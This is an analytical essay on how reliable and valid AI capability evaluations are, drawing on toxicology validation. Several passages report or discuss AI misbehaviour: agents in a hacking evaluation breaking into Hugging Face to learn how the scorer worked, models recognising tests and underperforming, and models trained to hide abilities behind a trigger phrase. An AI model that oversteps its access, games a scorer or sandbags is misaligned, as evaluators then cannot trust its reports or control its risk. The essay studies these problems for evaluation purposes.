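A score varies for several reasons at once. Suppose an evaluator runs a model on some tasks, with one or more harnesses and graders. Each result can be written as *X = μ + T + R + H + G*, where *μ* is the model's average performance over all the conditions that interest the evaluator. The other terms are the effects of the task, the run, the harness and the grader. If they are independent, the variance of the model's average score is:

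*σ²(T)/n(T) + σ²(R)/(n(T)·n(R)) + σ²(H)/n(H) + σ²(G)/n(G)*

Each *σ²* is the variance from one source, and each *n* is the number of tasks, runs per task, harnesses or graders. The formula leaves out combined effects, such as a harness that helps with some tasks but not others. Psychologists call this approach generalisability theory, and Cronbach was one of its main developers.

The formula shows which kind of repetition is worth doing. In an invented benchmark of 80 tasks, the model always solves 20, never solves another 20, and solves each of the remaining 40 half the time. The variance from tasks and the variance from runs are both 0.125. Suppose scores also typically vary by 5 percentage points from one harness to another and by 3 points from one grader to another. The table gives the standard error of the average score, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the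 true one.

| Runs per task | From tasks and runs only | Including one harness and one grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 7.1 points |

Additional runs hardly help after the first few. Ten runs with each of three harnesses would reduce the error to 5.8 points, which is better than a hundred runs with one harness. An evaluator who cares only about these 80 tasks, perhaps to compare two models on them, can ignore the variance from tasks. In that case, ten runs reduce the error due to tasks and runs from about 4 points to just over 1.

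Real agents' results also vary between attempts, much like the invented agent's. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which two openly available models made ten attempts at each of the 79 hacking exercises in Intercode. One model solved 57% of the exercises in some attempts but not in others, and for the other model the figure was 49%. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

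The same tests varied the setup one item at a time. Neither changing the agent's instructions nor removing individual tools made a significant difference. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, lowered one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Both models did much worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, than on Intercode.

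This suggests that tasks affect results more than small adjustments to a harness do. But all the variations changed a shared setup, so they probably understate how much two evaluators' results would differ if each built its own.

### What happened when government institutes tested together

Seah and colleagues reported on the third joint exercise of an international network of government AI institutes, whose members include Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. The network published the exercise in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that Singapore and South Korea ran on their own. The three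 sets of tests divided the work differently, so they give information about different sources of variation.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | What they tested | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 2025 | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two models, 119 exercises, ten attempts each | Effects of runs and settings |
| Leaks and fraud, 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two models, 156 tasks in each of nine languages, one attempt each | Disagreement between graders |
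| Leaks in everyday work, 2026 | Singapore and South Korea separately | Three models, 12 scenarios, ten attempts each | Disagreement between evaluators |

The 2026 exercise is the closest of the three to a trial between laboratories. In one scenario, an AI assistant has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. According to the notes, the assistant's employer is considering suing that company. The assistant succeeds fully only if it does everything asked and keeps the possible lawsuit out of emails to outsiders.

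Singapore and South Korea each wrote six scenarios, and both institutes ran all 12. They used the same three AI models as agents and the same fourth model as grader, but each built its own software and simulated workplaces. Each workplace included a customer or employee who gave the instructions, also played by the fourth model. The agent conversed with this simulated person directly in Singapore's version and by calling a tool in South Korea's. The table counts the attempts in which an agent met every requirement for both correctness and safety.

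| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's setup | South Korea's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| South Korea | A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| South Korea | B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| South Korea | C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

In five of the six rows, the two institutes' results are within five percentage points of each other, a smaller difference than chance alone would often produce with 60 attempts. Singapore's totals are lower in some rows because it left out attempts that reached its step limit. If those count as failures, the institutes differ by at most one success in 60 on the Korean scenarios. Baek and colleagues conclude that the results varied despite efforts to align the two setups, and that this shows how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software,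 but their figures are more encouraging than that.

The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, with 58% against 35%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 1% of single comparisons, and at least once in six comparisons about 6% of the time, so the gap is probably real. It comes entirely from correctness, since Model B handled the data safely in all 60 attempts in Singapore and in 59 of 60 in South Korea.

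The gap would matter to anyone choosing a model. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B completed the whole task correctly more often than the other two models in Singapore's setup (35 times, against 30 and 23) but less often than either in South Korea's (21 times, against 26 and 25). Two competent institutes using the same scenarios, models and grader would have ranked Model B first in one case and last in the other. Both would still have found that Model B was the safest with data, and that the other two often completed a task correctly while leaking some.

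Toxicologists would not strictly call this a test of reproducibility, because the OECD's definition requires every laboratory to follow the same standardised protocol. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between the setups to see whether a problem appeared under different conditions. Close agreement is therefore more impressive than it would be under a shared protocol, but a gap is harder to interpret. Model B's gap could come from the limits on steps, the simulated user or the tools, and the design can't separate their effects.

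The simulated user is a source of variation with no obvious equivalent in a test on cells. In some attempts it invented approvals or booking details that were not in the scenario, and sometimes it began acting as the assistant. Baek and colleagues reduced the inventions by giving the simulated user more information about each scenario.

### Rerunning an evaluation months later

The exercises compared different setups rather than different dates, so evaluators can learn little from them about whether a result would hold a year later. Toxicologists build checks for changes over time into each experiment. The MCF-7 laboratories tested oestrogen, a weak oestrogen-like substance and a strong oestrogen blocker alongside the chemicals. If the blocker reduced growth in wells that should have contained no oestrogen, the staff knew the wells were contaminated and had to repeat the experiment. They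 also thawed a new batch of cells after a set number of generations.

An AI evaluation can change over time for similar reasons. Its software libraries change, the supplier replaces the grading model, or the person who knew which settings mattered leaves. Some evaluations also use live services. South Korea's setup posted messages to a real Slack workspace because its staff could not easily build a local copy, so a rerun would depend on Slack working the same way.

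### Do the graders agree?

Two graders can score the same transcripts differently. The 2025 exercise measured this in its part on leaks and fraud. Singapore ran the tests, two AI models judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and people from the participating countries then judged the same transcripts in their own languages. The organisers kept the models' verdicts off the human annotators' main sheets to avoid influencing them, much as validation studies send out chemicals labelled with codes instead of names.

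Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, the agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, and the grading models classified the request as harmless. In others, the agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure, but some of the models passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

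A disagreement rate of 15% or 20% can distort a score considerably when errors go mostly in one direction. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 23% of tasks, the average for the weaker agent in this exercise, and a grading model correctly passes 90% of the safe attempts but also passes 20% of the unsafe ones. The model would disagree with a perfect grader on only 18% of tasks, but it would report a safety rate of 36%. More runs would not help, because the same bias would affect each of them.

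Agreement rates also need a correction for luck, since two graders who fail most attempts will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa makes this correction:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The lenient grader in the example agrees with the perfect one 82% of the time. Chance alone would produce 58% agreement, so kappa is about 0.58. The specialists who coded papers for Bean and colleagues agreed about as well, averaging 0.52 on a similar scale.

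The human verdicts are not a perfect reference either. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed about the same transcript, for instance over whether sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it was harmful. Some annotators gave a verdict on nearly everything, while others marked difficult cases as impossible to judge. As with the Draize test, some of the new method's apparent error comes from errors in the reference it is compared with.

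Baek and colleagues tried to make grading more consistent by replacing broad questions with narrow factual ones. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it contained sensitive information. Each task had 5 to 15 such criteria. The grading model read the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message, so it detected when an agent told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached but sent the email without it. But a list of narrow questions covers only the leaks its writers thought of, which may lower content validity.

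Singapore and South Korea used the same grading model, so any systematic error it made would have affected both sets of scores equally. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the grading was right. In a future exercise, the institutes could each choose their own grader and then exchange transcripts to find out how much of any gap in scores comes from grading.

### Consistent and wrong

The Korean agency's results for oestrogen blockers show how a reliable test can still be invalid. Its repeated tests agreed for 11 of 12 chemicals, more than at either of the other laboratories, but it classified only 8 of 13 correctly, fewer than either. Its misses included raloxifene, a strong blocker that every laboratory used as the standard in the same experiments.

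AI benchmarks can fail in the same way. Because grading is automated, the SWE-bench test that rejected every fix without the function name `get_annotation` would reject them on every run, for every evaluator. Two evaluators who use the same benchmark also share its errors, so agreement between their results is better evidence that they ran it carefully than that it measures what it is meant to.

Unreliability limits validity. Psychologists express reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. If a test has reliability *ρ(x)* and the outcome it should predict has reliability *ρ(y)*, random error limits the expected correlation between them to *√(ρ(x)·ρ(y))*.

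Suppose evaluators compare models' scores on a cyber range with their success against consenting companies. If the range scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the company results have a reliability of 0.7, the correlation between them will be about 0.65 at best, even if the range measures exactly the right ability. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.5 might conclude that the range is unrealistic, when much of the shortfall came from too few runs. By a standard formula, tripling the number of runs would raise the reliability of the range scores to about 0.82 and the maximum correlation to about 0.76.

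Reliability in this sense also depends on which models the evaluators include. Ten runs per model are enough to separate models that never get past the first few steps of "The Last Ones" from models that finish it, so a study with a wide mix of models would find the range quite reliable. But among the strongest models, most of the difference between scores such as 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 could be luck. A reliability figure from the wide mix would be misleading for a regulator choosing between two of the strongest.

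## What goes wrong when the tested system changes every month?

A test doesn't fail just because the system being tested is new. New chemicals, like new AI models, appear constantly, and a validated toxicity test works on them as long as they fall within its applicability domain.

Change matters when a new substance is different in kind from earlier ones. Nanomaterials, for example, needed their own OECD Test Guidelines because the older ones were designed for ordinary chemicals. According to ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024), a method whose developers don't understand its biological mechanism may be usable only within the limits of the data used to validate it. AI evaluators rarely know why a model succeeds at a task, so by this standard their tests apply only within narrow limits.

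New models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, whereas new chemicals are not generally more toxic than older ones. Developers also train new models on text that may include the tests, which has no equivalent for chemicals. As a result, models can reach the maximum score, find new ways to get the answers, remember the questions, or recognise a test. The best setup can also change from one model to the next, and companies withdraw models that evaluators tested earlier.

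### Scores reach the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark is only stagnating. The ceiling can be lower than 100%. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If models could solve none of those without having seen the answer, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the best score of 80.9% would have been closer to saturation than it looked.

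*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) applies a cruder rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any family of models has reached 80%. By that rule, 27 of 52 reasoning benchmarks were saturated, including nearly all those released before 2025. Some of the saturated benchmarks could probably still separate good models from very good ones.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is a recent example. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The tier was hard enough at launch by the standard of *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark.

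Saturation matters less if a regulator only wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, provided the threshold is below the test's ceiling. A corrosion test can likewise serve its purpose even if it puts two strong acids in the same top category. But the regulator can't tell how far past the threshold a model is, which matters if a somewhat stronger model would need much stricter safeguards.

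Developers also stop reporting scores on saturated tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It cautions that a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing. Someone comparing a 2026 model with a 2023 model may therefore struggle to find a test with reported scores for both.

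### Models find another way to the answer

Test designers usually have a particular method of solution in mind. A mathematics problem may be meant to require an ingenious argument, but a model that can write and run programs may find the answer by checking millions of cases. Its score is then correct but means something different from the score of an earlier model that couldn't run programs.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The break-in showed a hacking ability arguably more worrying than the one being tested. But if an agent uses knowledge of the scorer to do well, its score no longer measures how well it can solve the exercises.

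Toxicologists face a milder version of this problem, which is why the MCF-7 test has a confirmation step. ICCVAM tells developers to identify anything in a method that could falsely alter its signal. A developer can do much of this once, because a chemical interferes with a dye in the same way every year, but an AI evaluator has to repeat the search with each stronger model.

### Models have seen the questions, or recognise the test

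If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, part of its score comes from memorised answers. Suppose a model solves 40% of unseen tasks and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the benchmark. It will score 25% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%. A better model that solves 50% of unseen tasks but has memorised no answers will score 50% and rank below it.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2, for example, used release notes from a later version of the software it was supposed to repair. Contamination tends to grow with time, because models trained before a benchmark appears cannot have learned from it, while the training data of later ones may include its questions, solutions and discussions of them. The same 500 problems are therefore a different test for each generation of models. Contamination does not show up as unreliability, because a model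 that has memorised an answer will probably give it on every run.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the instructions are unusually tidy or the company in the scenario is obviously invented. If it then behaves more cautiously than usual, or performs below its ability, evaluators may misjudge how it will act outside the test. Repeating the test doesn't help because the same cues are present each time, and toxicology offers no remedy because chemicals can't detect that they are being tested.

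Test recognition would be most serious for a finding that a model is safe, because a model that recognises a test can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks. Breaking into a simulated network is therefore still good evidence of ability, provided the agent really did the work. Failing to break in is weaker evidence of inability than it would be for a program that couldn't tell a test from ordinary use.

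### Each model needs a different setup

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. That is reasonable for ranking models, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and the attacker would use whichever harness worked best. Using the same harness for every model may therefore understate the danger, and by a different amount for each. If evaluators tune the harness to each model, part of any difference in scores will come from how much effort they spent on each.

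In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues described, small changes to a shared setup made little difference on hacking tasks. The two findings are compatible, because altering an instruction or removing a single tool is a much smaller change than replacing the system that manages a model's memory.

### Old models disappear

OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (April 2025) that it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview in its API, the service outside developers use to access its models, on 14 July. That was less than five months after the model's release. If an evaluator published a score for the model in June, an independent team had only a few weeks to check it.

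Withdrawing a model also makes it harder to repair a test. After Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores on the old version were not comparable with scores on the new one. An old model has to be run again to get a score on the new version, so it must still be available. A toxicologist who improves a test can usually buy the same solvent that another laboratory used in 1985 and run the improved test on it.

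### How long does validation take?

Validating a toxicity test is very slow compared with these changes. The OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* puts validation at "a couple of years or more". An OECD brochure from December 2024 adds 1.5 to 3 years for turning the method into a Test Guideline, with limited overlap between the two stages. The animal-protection group ICAPO (2026) gives one to three years for the OECD's part.

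| | Time |
|---|---|
| Validating a toxicity test | About 2 years or more |
| Turning it into an OECD Test Guideline | 1.5–3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation | 14 months |
| Corrected version of Tier 4, from release to saturation | 3 months |
| GPT-4.5 Preview, from release to withdrawal from OpenAI's API | Under 5 months |

An evaluator who began a process this long on the day Tier 4 launched would still have been working on it when the tier stopped being useful for comparing the best models. The version with corrected answers, which a regulator should have wanted, lasted only from June to September 2026.

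Validation costs more per year of use when a test is soon replaced. A validation study costs about $400,000, the middle of Harrill's range, and the OECD's estimate is similar, at 200,000 to 500,000 euros for laboratory costs without staff. If laboratories use the test for 20 years, the study costs $20,000 per year of use, but if the test lasts 14 months, it costs about $340,000 per year.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to toxicology, because it sets the time needed to validate one kind of test against the useful life of another. Tier 4 is also an extreme case, and a test with a fixed danger threshold could remain useful for longer. Much of the delay in toxicology comes from things that AI evaluators could avoid. Harrill lists funding gaps, the loss of key staff or instruments, and the difficulty of shipping chemicals across borders. An AI benchmark can be sent to another country in minutes.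 Experiments on a test using fish gill cells took less than two years, in 2015 and 2016, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2021.

Some of the work would still be slow, since engineers have to check a benchmark's problems by hand and a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months. AI evaluation may also share an incentive problem with toxicity testing. The OECD says that academic researchers are mostly not interested in validation, because repeating experiments doesn't attract journals and does little for a career.

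### How toxicologists are loosening the process

Toxicologists also think their validation process is too slow. ICCVAM's March 2024 report, prepared with input from 17 federal agencies, retired the committee's 1997 criteria and called one-size-fits-all validation outdated. The report covers new approach methodologies, which are tests and computer models that can help replace or reduce animal testing. It keeps the OECD's principles but says the process built on them has been long and expensive in practice.

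Ring trials, in which several laboratories test the same method, become less central. ICCVAM says that passing one should not give a method a universal status of "validated", and it lists testing in several laboratories as a step to take "if needed". Such testing may be unnecessary or impossible for large robotic screening systems, for example. Developers are instead expected to do more work in their own laboratory by mapping every likely source of variation, including control measurements in each run, and charting those measurements over time to detect drift.

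Comparison with animal data also becomes less important. Some drug targets exist only in people, so an animal result would be no guide to the human one, and a test on human cells might be better evidence. ICCVAM thinks the comparison may not be necessary in such cases. It still recommends one when the animal test captures a complex effect that the new method covers only in part, particularly if nobody fully understands the mechanism. Many laws also require a new method to protect people at least as well as the old one.

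The amount of evidence a method needs should depend on its context of use, the report's term for a statement of what the method is for. Screening, for example, needs less evidence than setting a safe dose. Developers may do best to start with one narrow use and add others as data accumulate. *Validation Powerlifting* (Daniel, Casey and colleagues, 2025) describes forums where developers present their methods to the people who would use the results and hear what evidence is still missing.

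The OECD began revising its guidance, GD 34, in 2023. Zuang (2023), in *Update on OECD GD 34 and ICATM views*, a European Commission presentation, says the principles are still valid but the process is out of date. She reports a shift towards results from within one laboratory and successful transfer to a second, with less weight on large ring trials. Kovatch (2024), in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*, lists among the priorities whether a trial with three or more laboratories and many chemicals is always necessary.

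The main new tool is a set of readiness criteria for deciding whether a method is worth an expensive study. In Harrill's account of the drafts, developers describe the method's regulatory purpose, main sources of variation, applicability domain, and how well its results repeat over time in their own laboratory. They then report what happened when at least one other laboratory tried the protocol, how they managed conflicts of interest, and whether an independent party audited the data. The answers don't have to be scored, and validation bodies can use them to choose between methods.

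The OECD has not yet published the revision, so the 2005 text remains its current guidance. If the work finishes in 2027, as ESTIV expects, the update will have taken about four years, a long time by AI standards.

### What AI evaluators could borrow, and what it would cost

The readiness criteria are the easiest part to borrow. Before anyone relies on an AI evaluation, its builders could state the decision it is meant to inform, rerun it after a few weeks, and give the instructions to one outside team. These steps require far less than a full validation study, yet many evaluations have been run only by their builders and would not meet them. An independent audit might also have found the faults in SWE-bench Verified sooner, though OpenAI's own review in 2024 missed them.

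AI evaluators could also give some tests an intermediate status. Zuang raises the possibility of an OECD category below Test Guidelines, for methods that are well described and repeatable in one laboratory but have not yet been transferred to another. Evaluators could act on positive results from such a test but not on negative ones, as toxicologists do with some screening tests. This fits ICCVAM's view that a test should need more evidence when a decision relies on it more heavily.

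Dropping ring trials means missing some faults, because they appear only when several laboratories try a method, as happened with the MCF-7 test. In other trials the cause was as small as plastic plates that differed from region to region, even from the same manufacturer. If a hidden difference in procedure would spoil the results of one laboratory in three, transferring the method to a single new laboratory has a 33% chance of revealing it, while transferring it to three has about a 70% chance.

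Some evidence points the other way. Zuang argues that ring trial results often reflect the quality of the laboratories more than that of the method. She also gives figures for validated skin and eye tests. Ten of these tests have a single figure for agreement within laboratories and another for agreement between them. Agreement between laboratories was never more than nine percentage points lower, and for four tests it was equal or higher. But all of these tests had passed validation, so the list excludes methods like MCF-7, where the two figures were far apart.

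Testing may also become less independent. According to Zuang, most past validation studies did not follow Good Laboratory Practice, which was not a problem because independent parties coordinated them. Commercial parties now manage these studies, so she thinks demonstrating data integrity has become more important. AI evaluation is already less independent, since developers run many of the important tests on their own models. If outside replication becomes optional, an independent audit of the raw transcripts and scoring should still be required.

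The looser rules on reference data are much harder to apply to AI evaluation. ICCVAM can sometimes do without a comparison with animal data because biologists know how a chemical that binds to a particular protein goes on to cause an allergy or disrupt a hormone. AI evaluators have no comparable account of how success on a benchmark leads to success in the world, so without data on real-world outcomes they would have little to rely on except the test's resemblance to the real task. They can reasonably save time by using fewer laboratories, but not by cutting back on checks of scores against what models actually do.

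Other agencies may also be less likely to accept results from a flexible process. The OECD says that data from validated methods are less open to dispute and give greater legal certainty. If every agency judges a method for its own purpose, an agency elsewhere may reject it, and ICCVAM acknowledges that this happens. AI regulators do not yet have a system of mutual acceptance, and they would find it harder to build one if each had approved different tests for different uses.

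## What can take the place of reference chemicals?

Toxicologists can tell when a test has gone wrong partly because they keep running it on chemicals whose effects they already know. AI evaluators need an equivalent that stays the same while new models arrive every month. They could keep a set of older models to retest, train models to have or lack a particular ability, give people the same tasks, or carry some tasks over from one version of a test to the next.

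In a validation study, reference chemicals show how accurate and repeatable a test is. In routine work, laboratories also use them as a positive control, which should always produce the effect, and a negative control, which never should. The OECD regards these controls as a sign that the test is working under that day's conditions, and the criteria for accepting an experiment usually include them. Laboratories set the acceptable range for each control during prevalidation.

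Reference chemicals, through the OECD's performance standards, also speed up the validation of a test that closely resembles a validated one, which the OECD calls "catch-up validation". AI evaluators might need this kind of validation most because they have to replace their tests often.

### What makes a good reference chemical?

The OECD's guidance describes what reference chemicals should be like, as far as possible.

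- They cover the range of responses, from strong to none, and the kinds of chemical that regulators will test.
- They have given consistent results in the validated test, and in the animal test or species that toxicologists compare it with.
- Together they reflect the validated test's accuracy, which presumably rules out a list of only the chemicals it gets right.
- They have a well-defined structure and purity. Laboratories should use the same batch where they can, and it should stay stable for the length of the study.
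- Laboratories can easily buy them.
- They are not excessively hazardous or expensive to dispose of.
- Any extra chemicals that a developer adds are not ones that helped to develop the test.
- In a validation study, laboratories normally receive them under code. Safety information can come in sealed envelopes, which staff open only in an emergency and must account for afterwards.

Two lists can both meet these criteria and still lead to different assessments of a test. In *Exploring Multi-Objective Trade-offs in Reference Compound Selection for Validation Studies*, Ohto, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025) examined lists that experts had chosen for studies by Japan's validation centre. They scored each list for variety in chemical structure, physical properties and toxicity, and used an algorithm to search for other lists of the same length. The experts' lists, random lists and the algorithm's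 lists balanced the three kinds of variety differently, and in an illustrative test with one machine-learning model, the results differed between lists. An AI evaluation could be affected in a similar way if its reference models all came from one company or were all good at programming.

The table gives a rough assessment of the AI substitutes.

| Criterion | Stored open models | Specially trained control models | People | Tasks kept between versions |
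|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the range | Up to some months behind the best models | Limited by the model they start from | Beyond the best models on some tasks | Limited by the hardest old tasks |
| Consistent | Yes, over enough runs | Yes, over enough runs | Vary from person to person | Yes, unless they leak |
| Well defined | Exact files, but unknown training data | One known change to a model | No | Yes |
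| Available | To anyone with the hardware | If their makers share them | Expensive to recruit | If their owner shares them |
| Safe to use | Little added risk | Only with harmless abilities | Yes | Depends on the subject |
| Not used to develop the test | Evaluators have to check | Usually | Usually | No |
| Can go out under code | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Does not apply |

### Keeping a panel of old models

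An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to download and run. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that an evaluator has stored, whereas OpenAI switched off GPT-4.5 Preview in its API within five months of releasing it. Two evaluators can also compare their files to confirm that they have the same model, a check that is more certain than any measurement of a chemical's purity.

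Identical model files can give different results, because a model's behaviour also depends on how the evaluator runs it. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that it used a compressed copy because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing the scores Z.ai published on two benchmarks. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. Evaluators who share a panel would have to agree on these settings as well as on the models. They should probably avoid renting the models from outside hosts, since a forum post, *How far behind are open models*, warns that hosts may provide degraded versions.

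Training data is harder to check. Developers seldom publish it, so evaluators often can't tell whether a panel model was trained on a test's questions. However, the model can't have been trained on questions written after its release. The panel can therefore help detect leaks. If newer models are far ahead of the panel on a test's old questions but only slightly ahead on equally difficult new ones, the newer models were probably trained on the old questions.

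Test developers may also have used a panel model to build the test. A developer who wants a hard benchmark might discard every question that a current model can answer. That model would then score low because of how the developer chose the questions, so it would be a poor reference for the finished test.

It is fairly easy to hide models' identities behind codes. An independent institute could run the models and give evaluators access to them as A, B and C, although evaluators might recognize a model by its style or because its name appears in its output. When laboratories receive hazardous chemicals under code, the OECD suggests that it may be best to treat each one as if it were the most dangerous in the group. Evaluators could likewise isolate every coded model as strictly as they would the most capable one.

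The main weakness of a panel is that evaluators know what its models can do mostly from other benchmarks, whereas toxicologists know what a reference chemical does to animals or people. Those benchmarks can disagree, as CAISI (2026) found when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open Chinese model. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the tests that CAISI had chosen before seeing any results, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. An evaluator using DeepSeek V4 Pro as a "strong" reference would have to decide which assessment to believe.

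A trial like Hong and colleagues' study of laboratory novices would provide better evidence. Its results would lose much of their value if the company withdrew the model, but if the trial used a panel model, evaluators could run that model on every later biology test and compare its score with the trial's result. One expensive trial could then serve as a reference for years. Companies that allow test attacks on their networks could provide the same kind of evidence for hacking.

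### Models with a known ability

An evaluator can be more certain of what a model can do if she has trained the ability into it. For example, she could train a model to write programs in an invented language and use it as a positive control, with a copy that lacks this training as the negative control. If the trained model doesn't score clearly higher, something is wrong with the evaluation.

For dangerous capabilities, she would also want a model that hides an ability, because a real model that recognised a test might do the same. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of harmless programming tasks, and her colleagues train it to solve only 10% unless the instructions include a certain phrase. A second team, which doesn't know the phrase, tries to draw out the ability and reaches 45%. It has recovered 35 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 70%. If the team had stayed at 10%, its failure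 to find a dangerous ability in another model would be very weak evidence that the ability was absent. Chemists check their instruments in a similar way, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and measuring how much of it the instrument detects.

A few successes would not establish that a team is good at detecting hidden abilities. If it detected them in all 10 control models, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%. With 30 out of 30, the lower limit would be about 90%. These figures assume that the controls are independent. Copies of one model with the same training would not be independent. A model that learned to hide an ability by itself might also be harder to catch than one trained to do so.

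Negative controls for dangerous subjects are hard to make, because a model that refuses to help may still have the ability. CAISI points out that people who run an open model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse. A model trained to forget a subject may also recover the knowledge after a little more training. A model whose developers left the subject out of its training data is probably a better negative control, though they would have had to plan this before training.

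The OECD's criterion on hazard is a good reason not to create models with real dangerous abilities as positive controls. Harmless substitutes can show whether a team is good at elicitation, but not whether the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities are valid. For example, finding a planted skill in an invented programming language doesn't show that a set of virology questions measures skill in virology.

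### People as the reference

Of these substitutes, only people can provide a reference for tasks that are too hard for the best models, because experts can still do some of them. METR's time horizons, described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, already use people's completion times to calibrate tasks, so METR can add new tasks without changing the meaning of the scale.

The human data are incomplete. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, in which some task lengths are based on how long people took and others are estimates. Long tasks matter most for evaluating the strongest models and take the most work to time. METR estimates that 31 tasks in the set would take a person at least eight hours. Timing three experts on each would require at least 744 hours of skilled work.

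Another problem is that tasks that are hard for people may be easy for models, and the reverse. A forum post, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, places several levels of human skill on the same scale as AI models but calls this "arguably quite objectionable", since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It tries a version with four abilities instead of one. METR has considered letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time it takes people. It called the effect unclear but thought it relatively unlikely to move its estimates outside their published intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals for the strongest models are already wide.

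Human baselines would be worth having even if they were useless as a scale, because an expert who completes a task with the same instructions and tools as the model proves that the task is possible. Many failures on SWE-bench came from broken tasks, and evaluators could then rule out that cause when a model fails.

### Linking two versions of a test

When evaluators replace part of a test, they can use the tasks that stay the same to put old and new scores on one scale. Psychologists call this linking, and its simplest form uses the Rasch model:

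*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))*

Here *P* is the chance that a model solves a task, *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. CAISI used this formula to combine results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Evaluators might set it at the average difficulty of a test's tasks. If the new version has more hard tasks, its zero point moves up, and an unchanged task gets a lower difficulty value than before. The table gives an invented example with three shared tasks.

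| Shared task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.23 | −0.17 | 0.4 |

The evaluators convert values from the new scale to the old one by adding 0.4 to every ability and difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.1 on the new scale has an ability of 1.5 on the old one. Its chance of solving task A is 88% on either scale, because its ability is 2.0 units above the task's difficulty on both.

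The three differences are not quite equal, so the correction has a standard error of about 0.06. This error accumulates as evaluators link successive versions, and would be about 0.12 after four links of this quality.

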